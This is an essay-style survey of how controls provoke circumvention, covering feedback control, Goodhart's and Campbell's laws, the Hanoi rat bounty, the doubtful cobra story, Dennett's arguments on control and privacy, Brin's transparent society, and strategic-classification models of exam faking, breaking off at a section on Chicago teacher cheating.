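# Gaming and counter-gaming: how attempts to control a system provoke new ways around the control

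## Control, gaming and counter-gaming explained

A gaming cycle is a contest between a controller and agents who have their own aims. The controller, which may be a government, an employer, a school or a computer program, tries to steer how the agents behave with rules, measurements, rewards and penalties. Some agents find a way around the control. The controller notices and responds with a countermeasure, and the search for a way around begins again. In his account of control, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this an "arms race of ploy and counterploy".

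Circumvention means getting around a control, whether by hiding from it, breaking it or gaming it. Gaming is the narrower term for following the letter of a rule, or scoring well on a measure, while defeating its purpose.

### Steering by feedback

In engineering, controlling something means keeping it near a target by measuring where it is and correcting the difference. A household thermostat does this by increasing the flow of fuel when the room is colder than the setting and cutting it when the room is warmer. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics*, used the thermostat as an example of a feedback loop with no human in it. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) defined feedback as control based on a machine's actual performance rather than its expected performance, and gave the example of a lift. The door should open only if the lift has actually reached the floor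 it was sent to, because otherwise a passenger may step into an empty shaft.

Feedback can fail even when no one interferes. Suppose each correction takes effect after a fixed delay and is *k* times the error it responds to, so that an error of 4 degrees becomes an error of 4*k* degrees in the other direction. If *k* is 0.5, the errors run 4, −2, 1, −0.5 and shrink toward zero, but if *k* is 1.5, they run 4, −6, 9, −13.5 and keep growing. Wiener put the limit on *k* for this simple case at 1.

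An engineer can fix that kind of problem with a gentler correction or a faster sensor. These fixes assume that whatever is being controlled doesn't care what the sensor reads, which is true of a room but may not be true of a tenant. If a landlord locks the thermostat at 18 degrees, a tenant who would like 22 can hang a bag of ice over the sensor. The heating then comes on and stays on, and retuning doesn't help because the control loop is responding correctly to a false reading. Unlike the room, the tenant wants a different temperature and understands the thermostat well enough to get one.

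The loop now has a second decision-maker. The *Introduction* on FBSwiki, the online companion to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines feedback as two systems connected so that each influences the other. That definition is broad enough to cover a landlord and a tenant, or a regulator and a bank.

### Opponents that scheme and opponents that don't

In *Progress and Entropy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener used two devils from theology to distinguish a fixed difficulty from an opponent that adapts. The Augustinian devil is only the measure of our own weakness. It may take all our effort to uncover, but once we have, it will not change its policy just to confuse us. The Manichaean devil wants to win, so it keeps its policy secret, bluffs, and switches to another policy when we start to work out the first.

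Wiener saw nature as an Augustinian opponent, one that is hard to decode but doesn't devise new ways to jam the signal. A physicist can therefore take as long as necessary, and the work is as good as the physicist's best moments. A chess player's worst moments count for more, because one mistake against an alert opponent loses the game. Wiener also thought that scientists were easy to dupe in war and politics because they were used to expecting an honourable enemy.

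Like a chess player, someone who writes rules for other people can be undone by one mistake. If a tax code has a thousand sound clauses and one bad one, many taxpayers will use the bad one. Most controlled agents are less hostile than the Manichaean devil, which is set on defeating us. They mostly want to get to work, pay less or pass the exam, and don't care about the controller's purpose either way. But they can still game the control, because gaming requires only an aim that differs from the controller's and some knowledge of how the control works.

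### Four responses to one rule

Bogotá has tried to reduce traffic by using number plates to decide which cars may be driven each day. In 2012, when the American economics radio programme Freakonomics reported on the scheme, cars with plates ending in 1, 2, 3 or 4 could not be driven on Friday, and those with plates ending in 5, 6, 7 or 8 could not be driven on Monday. A driver whose plate ends in 3 and who needs to travel on Friday has several options.

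Taking the bus or sharing a colleague's car is honest adaptation, since the motorist's behaviour changes in the way the city hoped. Driving anyway and risking the fine is open violation. Fitting a false plate is concealment, because the motorist breaks the rule and hides the breach. A black market in such plates had existed in Bogotá, though stiff penalties apparently put most people off. Buying a second car whose plate ends in a different digit is gaming. It is legal, but it lets the motorist drive every day of the week. Alexander Guzman, one of two university teachers who drove a visiting colleague to campus in a different car each morning, had done this, and said that his dean's household owned four cars.

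The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More police will deter open violations, and closer inspection will uncover false plates. Neither will stop drivers from using a second car to get around the rule, because doing so is legal. Only a change in the rule will stop that, and a clumsy change may penalize people who take the bus instead. The categories are not always clearly separate, since a family may have wanted a second car anyway, and one scheme can combine several of them.

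It is less certain how much harm the second cars did. Freakonomics lacked adequate data for Bogotá, but it reported that in Mexico City, which tried a similar rule, total driving went up and many of the extra cars were older, less efficient models.

### Proxies, and three laws about them

Bogotá's officials cared about congestion, and used number plates as a stand-in because a policeman could read them. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy. A proxy is useful as long as it changes along with the thing it stands for, and gaming works by changing the proxy without changing that thing. Three writers described this problem within a couple of years of each other in the 1970s, and people now often quote them as if they had made the same point.

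In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked in a discussion of British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. This is the original form of Goodhart's law. The Bank had found statistical relations between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates that looked stable, but they broke down at about the time it began to rely on them for policy. The familiar version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

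Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who was writing about how to evaluate social programmes. He warned that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts the process it is meant to monitor. His examples included police crime figures and school achievement tests.

The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's objection, published in 1976, to the large statistical models that governments used to forecast the effects of new policies. These models used past data to estimate how people spend, invest and set wages. But people had made those choices expecting the old policies to continue, so a new policy changes the behaviour the forecast depends on.

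Lucas's argument does not depend on gaming, since honest adaptation is enough to make the forecast wrong. Campbell comes closest to describing gaming, and adds a harm that the other two omit: a school that teaches to the test damages its teaching as well as the value of its test scores as a measure. Goodhart's remark concerns a statistical relation and does not specify why it fails. All three describe tendencies, without giving a rate or implying that every measure under pressure becomes worthless.

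### The Hanoi rat bounty

The historian Michael Vann found one of the best-documented cases by accident. In the 1990s, bored with tax records in the French colonial archives, he requested a dossier on the destruction of animals in the city and found about a hundred forms listing the number of rats killed per day in Hanoi from spring to July 1902. The dossier contained no explanation, so he pieced the story together from other archives, memoirs and medical records, as he told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*.

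The French had built modern sewers in their quarter of Hanoi. Brown rats arriving on ships and trains from China settled in the sewers, and residents reported rats climbing out of their toilets. Health officials panicked, Vann told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, because bubonic plague was spreading from southern China and researchers had recently identified rat fleas as its carrier.

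They first sent hired Vietnamese catchers into the sewers. Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902* reports that the hunt peaked at 20,114 rats on 12 June but did little to reduce the population, since a single pair can have 35 to 70 offspring a year. The sewer workers also went on strike. The city then offered the public a bounty of about one cent a rat. This bounty is the *control*. Officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked only for the tails.

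People *circumvented* the plan in several ways. Some cut off the tail and let the rat go so that it could breed. Others raised rats in villages just outside the city limits. A smuggling network brought in more rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. Thousands of tails arrived, and the officials were pleased with their plan for about three months. Then people began to see live rats without tails, and a health official came across a rat farm.

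The French used rat tails as a proxy for dead rats, dead rats as a proxy for fewer rats in Hanoi, and fewer rats as a proxy for less plague. Amputation broke the link between tails and dead rats. Farming and smuggling broke the link between dead rats and fewer rats, since killing a farmed or smuggled rat did not reduce the number in Hanoi. Insisting on whole carcasses would therefore have stopped the amputations but not the farming. In the terms of the Bogotá example, these schemes were mostly gaming, because the city asked for tails and received them, but they also depended on concealment, because they could last only while officials did not know where the tails came from.

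As a *countermeasure*, the authorities switched to quarantining the sick, burning their belongings and often their homes, and seizing corpses. Vann told Franceschini that these measures angered the population but that the French found them more effective. According to Saigoneer, demonstrations followed across the city, so people responded to the new control with open protest rather than a cleverer way of selling tails.

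The daily counts come from the archive, but Vann has explained them in two ways. In the accounts published by Freakonomics and Saigoneer, hired catchers made the big kills before the public bounty began. In the later conversation with Franceschini, he attributes the high counts to the bounty. If the second version is right, some of the rats recorded on those forms may have been alive. None of these accounts includes a count of living rats or an estimate of how many came from farms, so the common claim that the bounty left Hanoi with more rats is plausible but unmeasured.

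A pest can multiply under a bounty for reasons that have little to do with gaming. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army post in Georgia, began paying $40 for each wild pig's tail. Freakonomics interviewed Robert Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher who was tracking the pigs and had estimated about 1,000 at the start. Hunters reported killing more than that, yet the population grew. Cheating seemed likely, since one hunter claimed 30 pigs on a bare hill where the army drove tanks, and a local meat processor had taken calls from people wanting tails. But a drought was also ending, and the post was giving hunters cafeteria waste to use as bait, which fed the pigs very well.

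### The cobra story

Economists usually tell a different story, in which the British in Delhi offer a reward for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the breeders release their snakes when the government cancels the reward. The economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) and Le Breton's *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (2024) both found little evidence that it happened.

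The fullest search for evidence of cobra breeding is *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group that openly dislikes the story. The Madras government paid bounties on more than 1.25 million snakes in about a year from March 1872, then halved the rate and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper mentioned an allegation of breeding but doubted it because wild snakes were so plentiful. When the Bombay government asked naturalists about breeding in 1887, they called it "highly improbable" and suggested that the rumour arose from people collecting snakes' eggs and keeping them until they hatched. The group found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. Someone may still have bred cobras for money, but the evidence is far weaker than Vann's evidence for the rats.

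The same archives show that in 1877 the Bombay government refused to raise its snake rewards, arguing that this would "put a premium on breeding them". It cited no case of breeding, but acted on what it expected the public to do. A countermeasure can therefore come before any circumvention, and the circumvention it is meant to prevent may never happen.

### When a cycle stops

A gaming cycle converges when it settles into a state that then stays roughly the same. We can determine precisely whether a given cycle converges if every possible move is known in advance, but only much more roughly if somebody can think of a new move. In either case, the cycle can stop without the controller getting what they wanted.

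In Hanoi the contest over tails ended after one round, when the French gave up on tails. Bogotá's contest could also settle, if every household that can afford a second car buys one and the city leaves the rule as it is. Neither side would then gain by changing its own behaviour alone, which is an equilibrium, but the streets may be as full as they were at the start. Conversely, a shop may spend decades moving its cameras while thieves keep learning where they point, and still lose very little stock.

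## Dennett's argument from control to gamesmanship

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher who taught at Tufts University, came to the subject of control through free will. He thought that the free will worth wanting is a kind of self-control, and that other people threaten it more than the laws of physics do, because other people have plans for us. We learn to keep them from steering us, and Dennett's account of how we do this also helps to explain why controls provoke ways around them.

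The argument is scattered over several texts that Dennett wrote or co-wrote between 1984 and 2020. The version below is a reconstruction, and it is tidier than anything in them. In *Against Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Bruce Waller proposed doing away with blame and just deserts. Dennett objected in a 2012 review that people would abuse a system without them. But the word "gamesmanship", which the humorist Stephen Potter made popular in 1947 for the art of winning games without actually cheating, appears neither in the review nor in the debate that followed it, Clark, Dennett and Waller's *Exchange on Waller's "Against Moral Responsibility"*.

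1. To steer something, a controller needs information about its state.
2. If that something is an agent with its own aims, anyone who knows its state can use the knowledge to manipulate it.
3. Agents therefore hide their state, bluff about it, and probe for the controller's.
4. The controller looks for ways to see through the hiding and the bluffing.
5. Each new way of seeing gives the agents something new to get around, and the search begins again.

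Dennett gave good reasons for the early steps. The last one, which turns a single evasion into a cycle, has the least behind it.

### Bullets, missiles and drones

In *Elbow Room*, his 1984 book on free will, Dennett wrote that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Controlling something therefore takes more than causing it to happen. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, a philosophy lecture at Amherst College, used ballistic flight and remote control to explain the difference. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet to fly, but if the target steps aside, the bullet carries on to where the target was. A guided missile may still hit, because the operator or a device on board tracks the target and corrects the course.

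Unlike the bullet, the missile has the feedback that Wiener described. A good marksman can partly make up for the lack of feedback by measuring the wind and the distance before firing. This information stays accurate as long as nothing changes during the flight.

Engineers count a machine's degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which it can move. In the same lecture, Dennett pointed out that a drone's operator needs a button, knob or joystick for each degree of freedom, and that any without a control are out of the operator's control. People have far more degrees of freedom than any drone. In a 2020 interview with Tufts Now, his university's news site, Dennett put the number in the millions, because we decide what to think about next as well as where to put our arms and feet.

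Counting degrees of freedom helps to show where gaming happens. Bogotá's number-plate rule let the city restrict driving only by the last digit of the plate. Motorists could still choose how many cars to own, how old those cars were and how far to drive on the permitted days, and those who bought a second car used a freedom the city did not control. The motorists themselves controlled these remaining choices, whereas a drone's uncontrolled joint just flops about.

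Controllers often leave choices to others on purpose. Radio signals take several minutes to reach Mars, so a driver on Earth can't steer a rover around a rock that it is about to hit, and engineers move part of the control on board. An employer who hires a manager also hands over some control. The employer then needs to give only a few instructions, but has to rely on the manager's judgment about the details, and a manager, unlike a rover, has a career to look after.

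The claim that control needs information holds for steering, in which the controller has to respond differently to different states, but not for obstruction. A speed bump slows every car without measuring its speed, and a wall keeps people out without anyone knowing who they are. The claim doesn't depend on having an opponent, since a thermostat needs information just as a tax office does.

### Why self-control needs private thinking

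Sam Harris, a neuroscientist who denies that we have free will, once said that a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings. Dennett agreed, but used the remark to defend free will. At Amherst, he argued that loving your strings includes protecting them from people who would like to pull them, which requires keeping your thinking private.

Dennett gave a more vivid version in *Truth and Transparency* (2017), his address to graduating students at Trinity College in Connecticut. Coloured shapes drift and change on a cuttlefish's skin, much as they would on a flat-screen television. He asked the students to imagine a screen like that on their foreheads, showing every private thought. Anyone could then see what they wanted, and so what they lacked and were afraid of losing. A responsible agent, he said, needs a private workspace to weigh options and make plans without eavesdroppers.

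Rock-paper-scissors shows how an opponent can use such information. Suppose you choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who notices can play paper every time, and will win half the rounds, lose a quarter and draw a quarter. With one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the opponent gains an average of a quarter of a point per round. If you choose each move a third of the time and without any pattern, your opponent can do no better than break even on average. Dennett, in *How Life is Like a Game of Rock-Paper-Scissors*, suggested playing from a patternless list of moves and keeping the list secret. The secrecy matters as much as the randomness, because an opponent who has seen the list can win every round.

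In that game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Most of life isn't like that. Someone who wants to borrow money or meet a friend for lunch does better by being predictable. Dennett thought many people had inflated a sensible wish for privacy into a wish to be absolutely unpredictable, which free will doesn't require.

Manipulators can also exploit a single tendency without reading a whole mind. In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues asked students to work unpaid with young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. When the students refused, the experimenters asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo once, for two hours. Half agreed, compared with about one in six of the students who heard only the smaller request. The experimenters only had to know that people tend to answer a concession with a concession.

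Enoch Lambert and Dennett (2018) cited that experiment in *Getting by with a little help from our friends*, a commentary on the philosopher John Doris, who argues that we owe much of our agency to dealings with other people. They sympathized with his view, but objected that some social processes that seem to meet his criteria for supporting agency also expose us to the kinds of influence that worried him. They also pointed out "arms race" phenomena in those processes.

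Dennett makes the point most generally in *How Digital Transparency Became a Force of Nature* (Scientific American, 2015), which he wrote with Deb Roy, a media researcher at MIT. They wrote that an agent who reveals its state to another gives up some autonomy and risks being manipulated. They called the need for secrets one of the fundamental insights of game theory.

As a general rule, this is too strong. Game theorists also study situations in which both players gain by revealing what they know, like two drivers who meet on a narrow road and must agree on who will pull over. A patient who hides symptoms from a doctor gets worse treatment. Even enemies may share an interest, and Dennett's own example in the Trinity College address is the gazelle that leaps high into the air while a lion is chasing it. The leap shows the lion that this gazelle is too strong and fast to be worth chasing, and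 if the lion believes it, both animals save energy.

Dennett's argument needs only the weaker claim that revealing your state is dangerous when the other party's interests conflict with yours and it can act on what it learns. The other party does not have to get better with practice. A burglar, for example, can act on a single online post saying that you are on holiday.

### Hiding from someone with power over you

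Players of rock-paper-scissors are equals. Dennett's dispute with Waller concerned people who face an authority, and it comes closest to the gaming of rules.

Waller admired the no-blame systems that some industries, hospitals and air traffic controllers use. People who expect punishment for a mistake tend to hide it or shift the blame, so these organisations promise not to punish, and ask staff to report errors so that everyone can learn from them. In his review, Dennett accepted that the results were impressive but asked what would stop people from abusing the promise, such as an incompetent doctor who refuses to cooperate with a hearing, hides evidence or fabricates it. He answered that no-blame systems work only because anyone who goes too far can still face blame and punishment.

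Together, the two positions raise a problem that neither man solved. A hospital that punishes errors learns less about what is going wrong, because staff conceal them. If it stops punishing them, staff report more, but a careless doctor has less to fear. Waller mentioned a proposal for a mixed system, which Dennett thought sane. But any mixed system has to separate honest error from misconduct, and a doctor guilty of misconduct will want the case to look like an honest error.

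In the later exchange, Waller and Tom Clark, who hosted the debate on his website, wanted to move from punishment that people supposedly deserve toward measures that protect the public. Dennett gave the example of a mugger whom the state quarantines until it is safe to release him. The mugger will plead that he has learned his lesson, and Dennett asked how anyone would assess that. He also noticed that a defendant gains at trial by showing that he could not have done otherwise, but once in quarantine he gains by showing that in future he can.

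A fixed sentence largely avoids this difficulty, because a prisoner has much less reason to put on a performance when his release date doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of his mind. But some prisoners will stay inside after becoming harmless, and others will leave while still dangerous. Dennett didn't draw this conclusion, and he used the example mainly to show that judging whether someone has reformed is as uncertain as judging what he deserves. Still, his argument implies that a controller can sometimes reduce bluffing by making less use of the information that people bluff about.

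Dennett thought that under normal conditions the threat of punishment makes breaking the rules "all but unthinkable to almost everybody involved", so his argument doesn't imply that everyone hides or bluffs. But the temptation he described grows with the conflict of interest, and a controller may have to plan for it even if only a few people give in.

### Cambrian seas and clouds of chaff

So far the argument explains why someone would dodge a control once. Dennett and Roy turned to evolution to explain why dodges and the responses to them would keep provoking each other.

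Around 540 million years ago, over a geologically short period, animals developed a great variety of new body shapes, organs and ways of hunting. Biologists disagree about what set off this Cambrian explosion. The zoologist Andrew Parker proposed that it began when a chemical change made the shallow seas and the atmosphere much more transparent, which suddenly made eyesight very useful. Until then, animals had sensed one another by touch, or by differences in the water's pressure and chemistry. Now a predator could track its prey from a distance, and the prey could see it coming. Better eyes favoured faster movement, claws, shells and camouflage.

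In the Scientific American article, Dennett and Roy compared this to the effect of digital technology on organisations. Armies, churches, banks and governments had developed in the equivalent of murky water, where most knowledge was local and secrets were easy to keep. Social media and cheap data made the water clearer. Dennett and Roy expected organisations to respond first with their outer parts, such as public relations, marketing and legal departments, much as Cambrian animals had responded with shells and jaws.

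They saw one great difference between an organisation and an animal. An animal's cells have no curiosity about the wider world and, except in cancer, don't act against the animal, but an organisation consists of curious people who can talk to outsiders. Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about the US National Security Agency's surveillance programmes in 2013, showed how much damage one person could do to an organisation that depended on secrecy. Joel Brenner, a former senior counsel at the agency, concluded that few secrets would last and that the real aim of security was now to keep them secret for longer. So an organisation has to play the game against its own members as well as against outsiders.

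A squid or octopus escapes from a predator behind a cloud of ink. Military aircraft do something similar by dropping chaff, a cloud of metal scraps that reflects radar. Dennett and Roy predicted that organisations would release chaff made of "nothing but megabytes of misinformation". More sophisticated search engines would quickly detect it, they predicted, and this would provoke more convincing chaff.

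The evolutionary examples show that such a cycle needs little intelligence. In the abstracts for his *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, Dennett attributed a simple form of self-control even to bacteria, oak trees and ants. Moths came to look like bark without planning to, because those that resembled it were eaten less often and left more offspring. Something must adapt for the cycle to continue, but it can be a population rather than an individual. In Hanoi, too, nobody had to foresee the whole trade in rat tails, because people could try different tricks and copy the ones that earned money.

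The analogy is much weaker as evidence about organisations. It depends on a disputed hypothesis, and even if Parker is right about the Cambrian, what held for animals then may not hold for organisations now. The chaff prediction has no date or quantity, so it is hard to see what would have counted against it. Most importantly, the analogy can't show that every countermeasure has a workable way around it. Dennett and Roy had many examples of measures that provoked countermeasures, but such examples are easy to collect because people rarely write about controls that nobody tried to get around.

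### Cheap lies and expensive trust

Two years later Dennett was gloomier. He told the graduates at Trinity College that new media had taken the "friction" out of gathering information and had set off the arms race of ploy and counterploy. One result was the loss of the old idea that some sources, such as a newspaper of record, could settle a question of fact. He added that in arms races, both in war and in natural selection, advances in offence take fewer resources than the defences against them. "Skepticism is cheap, confidence is expensive," he said. An organisation may spend years carefully gathering and testing its evidence, and its opponents can still ruin its reputation with a few well-aimed lies.

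The point about reputation is persuasive, but the general claim is doubtful. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that in some evolutionary races the defender is under more pressure to improve than the attacker, because a rabbit that gets caught dies, while a fox that fails to catch it only misses a meal. In war, the advantage has shifted back and forth between attackers and defenders. Computer security provides better evidence on the question than either evolution or war.

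It isn't clear who counts as the attacker. In 2015 Dennett and Roy treated misinformation as a defence that an organisation uses to stop others from seeing inside it, but in 2017 Dennett treated it as a weapon for destroying someone else's reputation. The same ambiguity affects any contest over rules. The government sees a tax adviser who finds a loophole as attacking the tax code, while the client sees the adviser as defending the client's money. A gaming cycle depends on whether a new way around a control takes fewer resources than the controller's next response, not on who is called the attacker. That comparison will differ from one control to another.

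Dennett's remedy was to make speakers earn belief again, as the gazelle does by spending energy on a leap that a weak animal could not manage. He thought listeners should ignore doubters who have not yet earned a hearing, and stop passing on stories just because they are juicy. Anyone caught making false attacks on reliable sources should be punished according to what they value most, with loss of honour for those who value it, ridicule for those who value prestige, and exposure for those who value privacy. In 2023 he applied similar thinking to AI, urging watermarks for what he called "counterfeit people".

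If this worked, a good reputation would become so valuable that people who had one would tell the truth to protect it. Dennett wanted to start small, with what he called islands of trust among friends, colleagues and neighbours who get used to asking one another for their sources. He compared them to the three chronometers a sea captain takes on a voyage, so that if one disagrees with the other two, the captain can go with the majority.

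Enforcement is the weak point, because somebody has to condemn the liar, and the people best placed to do it are often on the liar's side. Dennett recalled that, as an activist against the Vietnam War, he had heard leaders of his own movement say things that were plainly false. He scolded a few of them in private but kept quiet in public, and in 2017 he still did not know whether he had been right. The chronometers have a similar weakness. A majority vote helps only if they don't all go wrong together, and friends often get their news from the same place.

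### Whether Dennett expected the race to end

Dennett warned the graduates not to expect any policy to be self-sustaining. He explained that once people trust those with good reputations, someone will find it worthwhile to build one patiently and then sacrifice it for one great deception. Organisations will always be vulnerable to moles for much the same reason. In both cases the safeguard creates the opportunity, because there's no point in faking something nobody trusts.

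A policy that doesn't sustain itself may still last if people keep working at it, so Dennett's argument need not imply endless escalation. In the same address, he hoped that trustworthy sources could become more secure again if people learned to test the attacks on them and penalised false ones. His Scientific American article with Roy had ended similarly, describing a self-limiting process in which people with better information hold large organisations to ordinary human standards.

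Dennett described most fully how such stability might work in his review of Waller. He compared the system of moral responsibility to a game like baseball, whose rules are artificial and often arbitrary. A ball that travels 350 feet may count as a home run while one that travels 348 feet is an out. He argued that the rule is fair because the players have negotiated it and can keep reconsidering it. He described raising children in a similar way. Parents, teachers and institutions watch for problems, try to compensate, track their successes and failures, and devise new schemes. The result looks stable from a distance, although people are always adjusting it.

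Waller replied that people can refuse to play baseball but can't very well refuse to live in society, so their taking part is weak evidence that they accept its rules. If he is right, this also matters for gaming. Someone who had no say in a rule may see no harm in using a loophole, because they have less reason to protect the rule's purpose than a player who helped to write it and expects to benefit from it.

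So Dennett allowed for stability that needs constant upkeep, but he didn't say how much upkeep or whether it would grow. If every countermeasure creates a new problem, the new problem may be smaller than the old one, in which case the cycle goes on forever but hardly matters. It may also be larger, and then the controller will eventually run out of money or patience. Dennett's argument allows for both outcomes, and telling which one applies requires a model of the particular contest or a record of the money and effort spent on it.

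### David Brin's case for letting everyone look

The science-fiction writer David Brin considered much the same technology and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he described two future cities with cameras on every street and very little crime. In one, the pictures go only to the police, while in the other, any citizen can look through any street camera and also watch what goes on inside police headquarters.

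Brin thought that cameras would spread regardless, and that they would keep getting smaller and cheaper. He thought laws against looking would stop ordinary people from watching, while the rich and powerful would find ways to continue. He argued that it was better to let everyone watch everyone, because people who abused what they saw would then risk getting caught. He pointed out that diners in a restaurant could stare at the next table all evening but mostly don't, because others would notice. He still wanted people to have some privacy, especially at home.

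This proposal is attractive as a response to gaming cycles. Much circumvention depends on secrecy, and the rat farms outside Hanoi would not have lasted long if officials could have looked into any yard. Controllers also misbehave in secret, and Brin would let the public watch them too.

Dennett's two essays on transparency contain a reply to Brin, though they don't mention him. Some information loses its value when everyone has it, even if access is equal. An exam that every student has read beforehand no longer measures what they know, even if the students can also read the examiner's diary. Governments keep new employment figures secret until a set time so that nobody can trade on them early, and committees deciding whether to give a professor tenure meet in private. Dennett's deeper reason was that people and organisations need a private workspace. They have to consider options that they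 will later reject, and they can't do so freely if opponents and critics see each one as it comes up.

Brin's side can fairly answer that the secrets in several of these cases are temporary. Examiners can publish the exam paper once the students have sat it, and the employment figures come out on schedule. Outsiders can then check whether the controller behaved properly, and the controller has lost nothing by waiting. The remaining disagreement is about how long a secret should last and who may see it in the meantime. Dennett called the virtues of transparency "considerable" and wanted people to think about its limits.

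Brin has more difficulty dealing with inequality of power. The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't give people equal use of it. If a police officer demands your identity card and you demand the officer's, you have both seen a card, but only the officer can make an arrest.

Secrets that have to last are a harder case for Dennett. The US tax authority doesn't publish the formulas it uses to choose whom to audit, because taxpayers who knew them could arrange their returns to avoid being selected. In 2023, researchers with access to confidential tax records estimated that the authority had been auditing Black taxpayers at roughly three to five times the rate of others. The authority doesn't record race on tax returns and may not have intended the difference, but taxpayers had little chance of discovering it themselves because they could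 see neither the formulas nor one another's audits.

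## Why people game the rules they are under

Some people game a rule because they expect to gain by doing so. A taxpayer who learned the audit formula, for example, might rearrange a return to suit it because the change costs little and may save a lot. Other people get around a rule because they resent having someone impose it on them. Either motive can start a gaming cycle, but they lead to different predictions. If people calculate, they should game more when they stand to gain more, and mostly where a small change in a measure makes a large difference to them. If they act from resentment, the amount of gaming should depend on who imposed the rule and how, and a controller may even do better with no rule at all.

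### A pass mark and the people just below it

*Strategic Classification* (2015), by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt and his colleagues, models the calculation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury wants to separate qualified people from unqualified ones, as a bank does with loan applicants, and publishes the rule it will use. Contestant stands for all the people being sorted. Each of them can spend money or effort to look different on paper, and chooses the best response, meaning whatever serves them best under the published rule. Jury's payoff is the share of people it sorts correctly after they respond. Looking different doesn't make anyone more qualified, so the model doesn't cover people who respond by actually improving, for example by studying.

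Suppose an exam board wants to pass everyone whose true score is 70 or more. Passing is worth 10 to a candidate, minus 1 for each point faked. If the board sets the pass mark at 70, a candidate whose true score is 64 fakes 6 points and comes out 4 ahead. A candidate at 55 would have to fake 15 points, which would leave them 5 worse off, so they accept the fail. Everyone from 60 up passes, assuming that a candidate at exactly 60, who only breaks even, also fakes.

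The board can do the same arithmetic. If it moves the mark to 80, a candidate at 69 would have to fake 11 points and gives up, while a candidate at 70 fakes 10 and passes. The board again selects exactly those who are truly at 70 or above. How far it has to move the mark depends on how many points candidates are willing to fake for a pass. In a similar example in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020), Jury only has to move the mark from 50 to 52.

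The table shows what happens if there is one candidate at each whole mark from 0 to 100.

| Pass mark | Lowest true score that passes | Unqualified candidates who pass | Spent on faking by the unqualified | Spent on faking by the qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| 75 | 65 | 5 | 40 | 15 |
| 80 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 55 |

Candidates spend 55 on faking in every row of the table. The higher mark has made the results accurate but has not reduced the faking. It has shifted the spending from people who should have failed to people who should have passed.

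Milli, Dragan and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, called this the social burden, meaning the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. With the mark at 80, it averages about 1.8 across the 31 qualified candidates. Milli and colleagues proved that in this kind of game, any gain to the institution raises the social burden. A higher mark can still be justified. One unqualified surgeon can do a lot of harm, so an exam board for surgeons might reasonably ask good candidates to bear some of that cost. But accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well the board has done.

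Raising the pass mark from 70 to 80 to allow for faking also works only if every candidate fakes. An honest candidate whose true score is 75 would have passed under the old mark but fails under the new one, while a candidate whose true score is 70 passes by faking. The higher mark therefore gives honest candidates a reason to start faking.

### When the cost of faking varies or is unknown

Suppose now that a faked point no longer costs every candidate the same. Wealthier candidates can easily afford coaching in exam tricks, so a faked point costs them 0.5, while it costs poorer candidates 2. A pass is still worth 10 to everyone, so wealthier candidates can fake up to 20 points and poorer ones only 5. With the pass mark at 80, wealthier candidates pass if their true score is at least 60, and poorer ones if it is at least 75. The board therefore passes some wealthier candidates with true scores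 in the 60s and fails poorer ones with true scores of 70 to 74.

A pass mark of 90 would be right for the wealthier group and 75 for the poorer one, so no single mark is right for both. To set two marks, the board would have to know which group each candidate belongs to, and candidates would then have a reason to fake that too. Milli and colleagues showed that strategic classification can disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups, and in this example the poorer candidates at 70 to 74 lose a pass they deserve.

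If the cost of faking a point is the same for everyone but the board has guessed it wrong, the pass mark will be too low or too high. The board may be able to estimate the cost from the scores. Nobody fakes more points than they need, so scores pile up at the pass mark and a gap opens just below it. With the mark at 80 and a cost of 1 per point, no one scores between 70 and 79. If the cost is 0.5, no one scores between 60 and 79. A wider gap therefore means a lower cost, although in a real exam luck would blur the edges. A board that corrects its mark each year must also allow for candidates responding to each change.

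Exams are also an easy case because the rule depends on one number. A bank may look at dozens of facts about an applicant, some much easier to change than others. *Strategic Classification* proves that if the difficulty of changing these facts can follow any pattern, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve, so a controller can't count on reaching one quickly through small improvements.

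Hardt and his colleagues found a method that comes as close as you like to the best rule for one natural class of faking costs. Jury doesn't need to know in advance who is qualified, because it can learn from a sample of people whose true quality somebody has checked. But Jury has to know what faking costs, and few real controllers do.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

The model predicts that people will cheat where a threshold makes cheating worthwhile. American school testing had many such thresholds in the 1990s and early 2000s. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* mentions that teachers in California schools with large gains in test scores could receive merit pay of up to $25,000, and that in some states the entire staff of a failing school had to reapply for their jobs.

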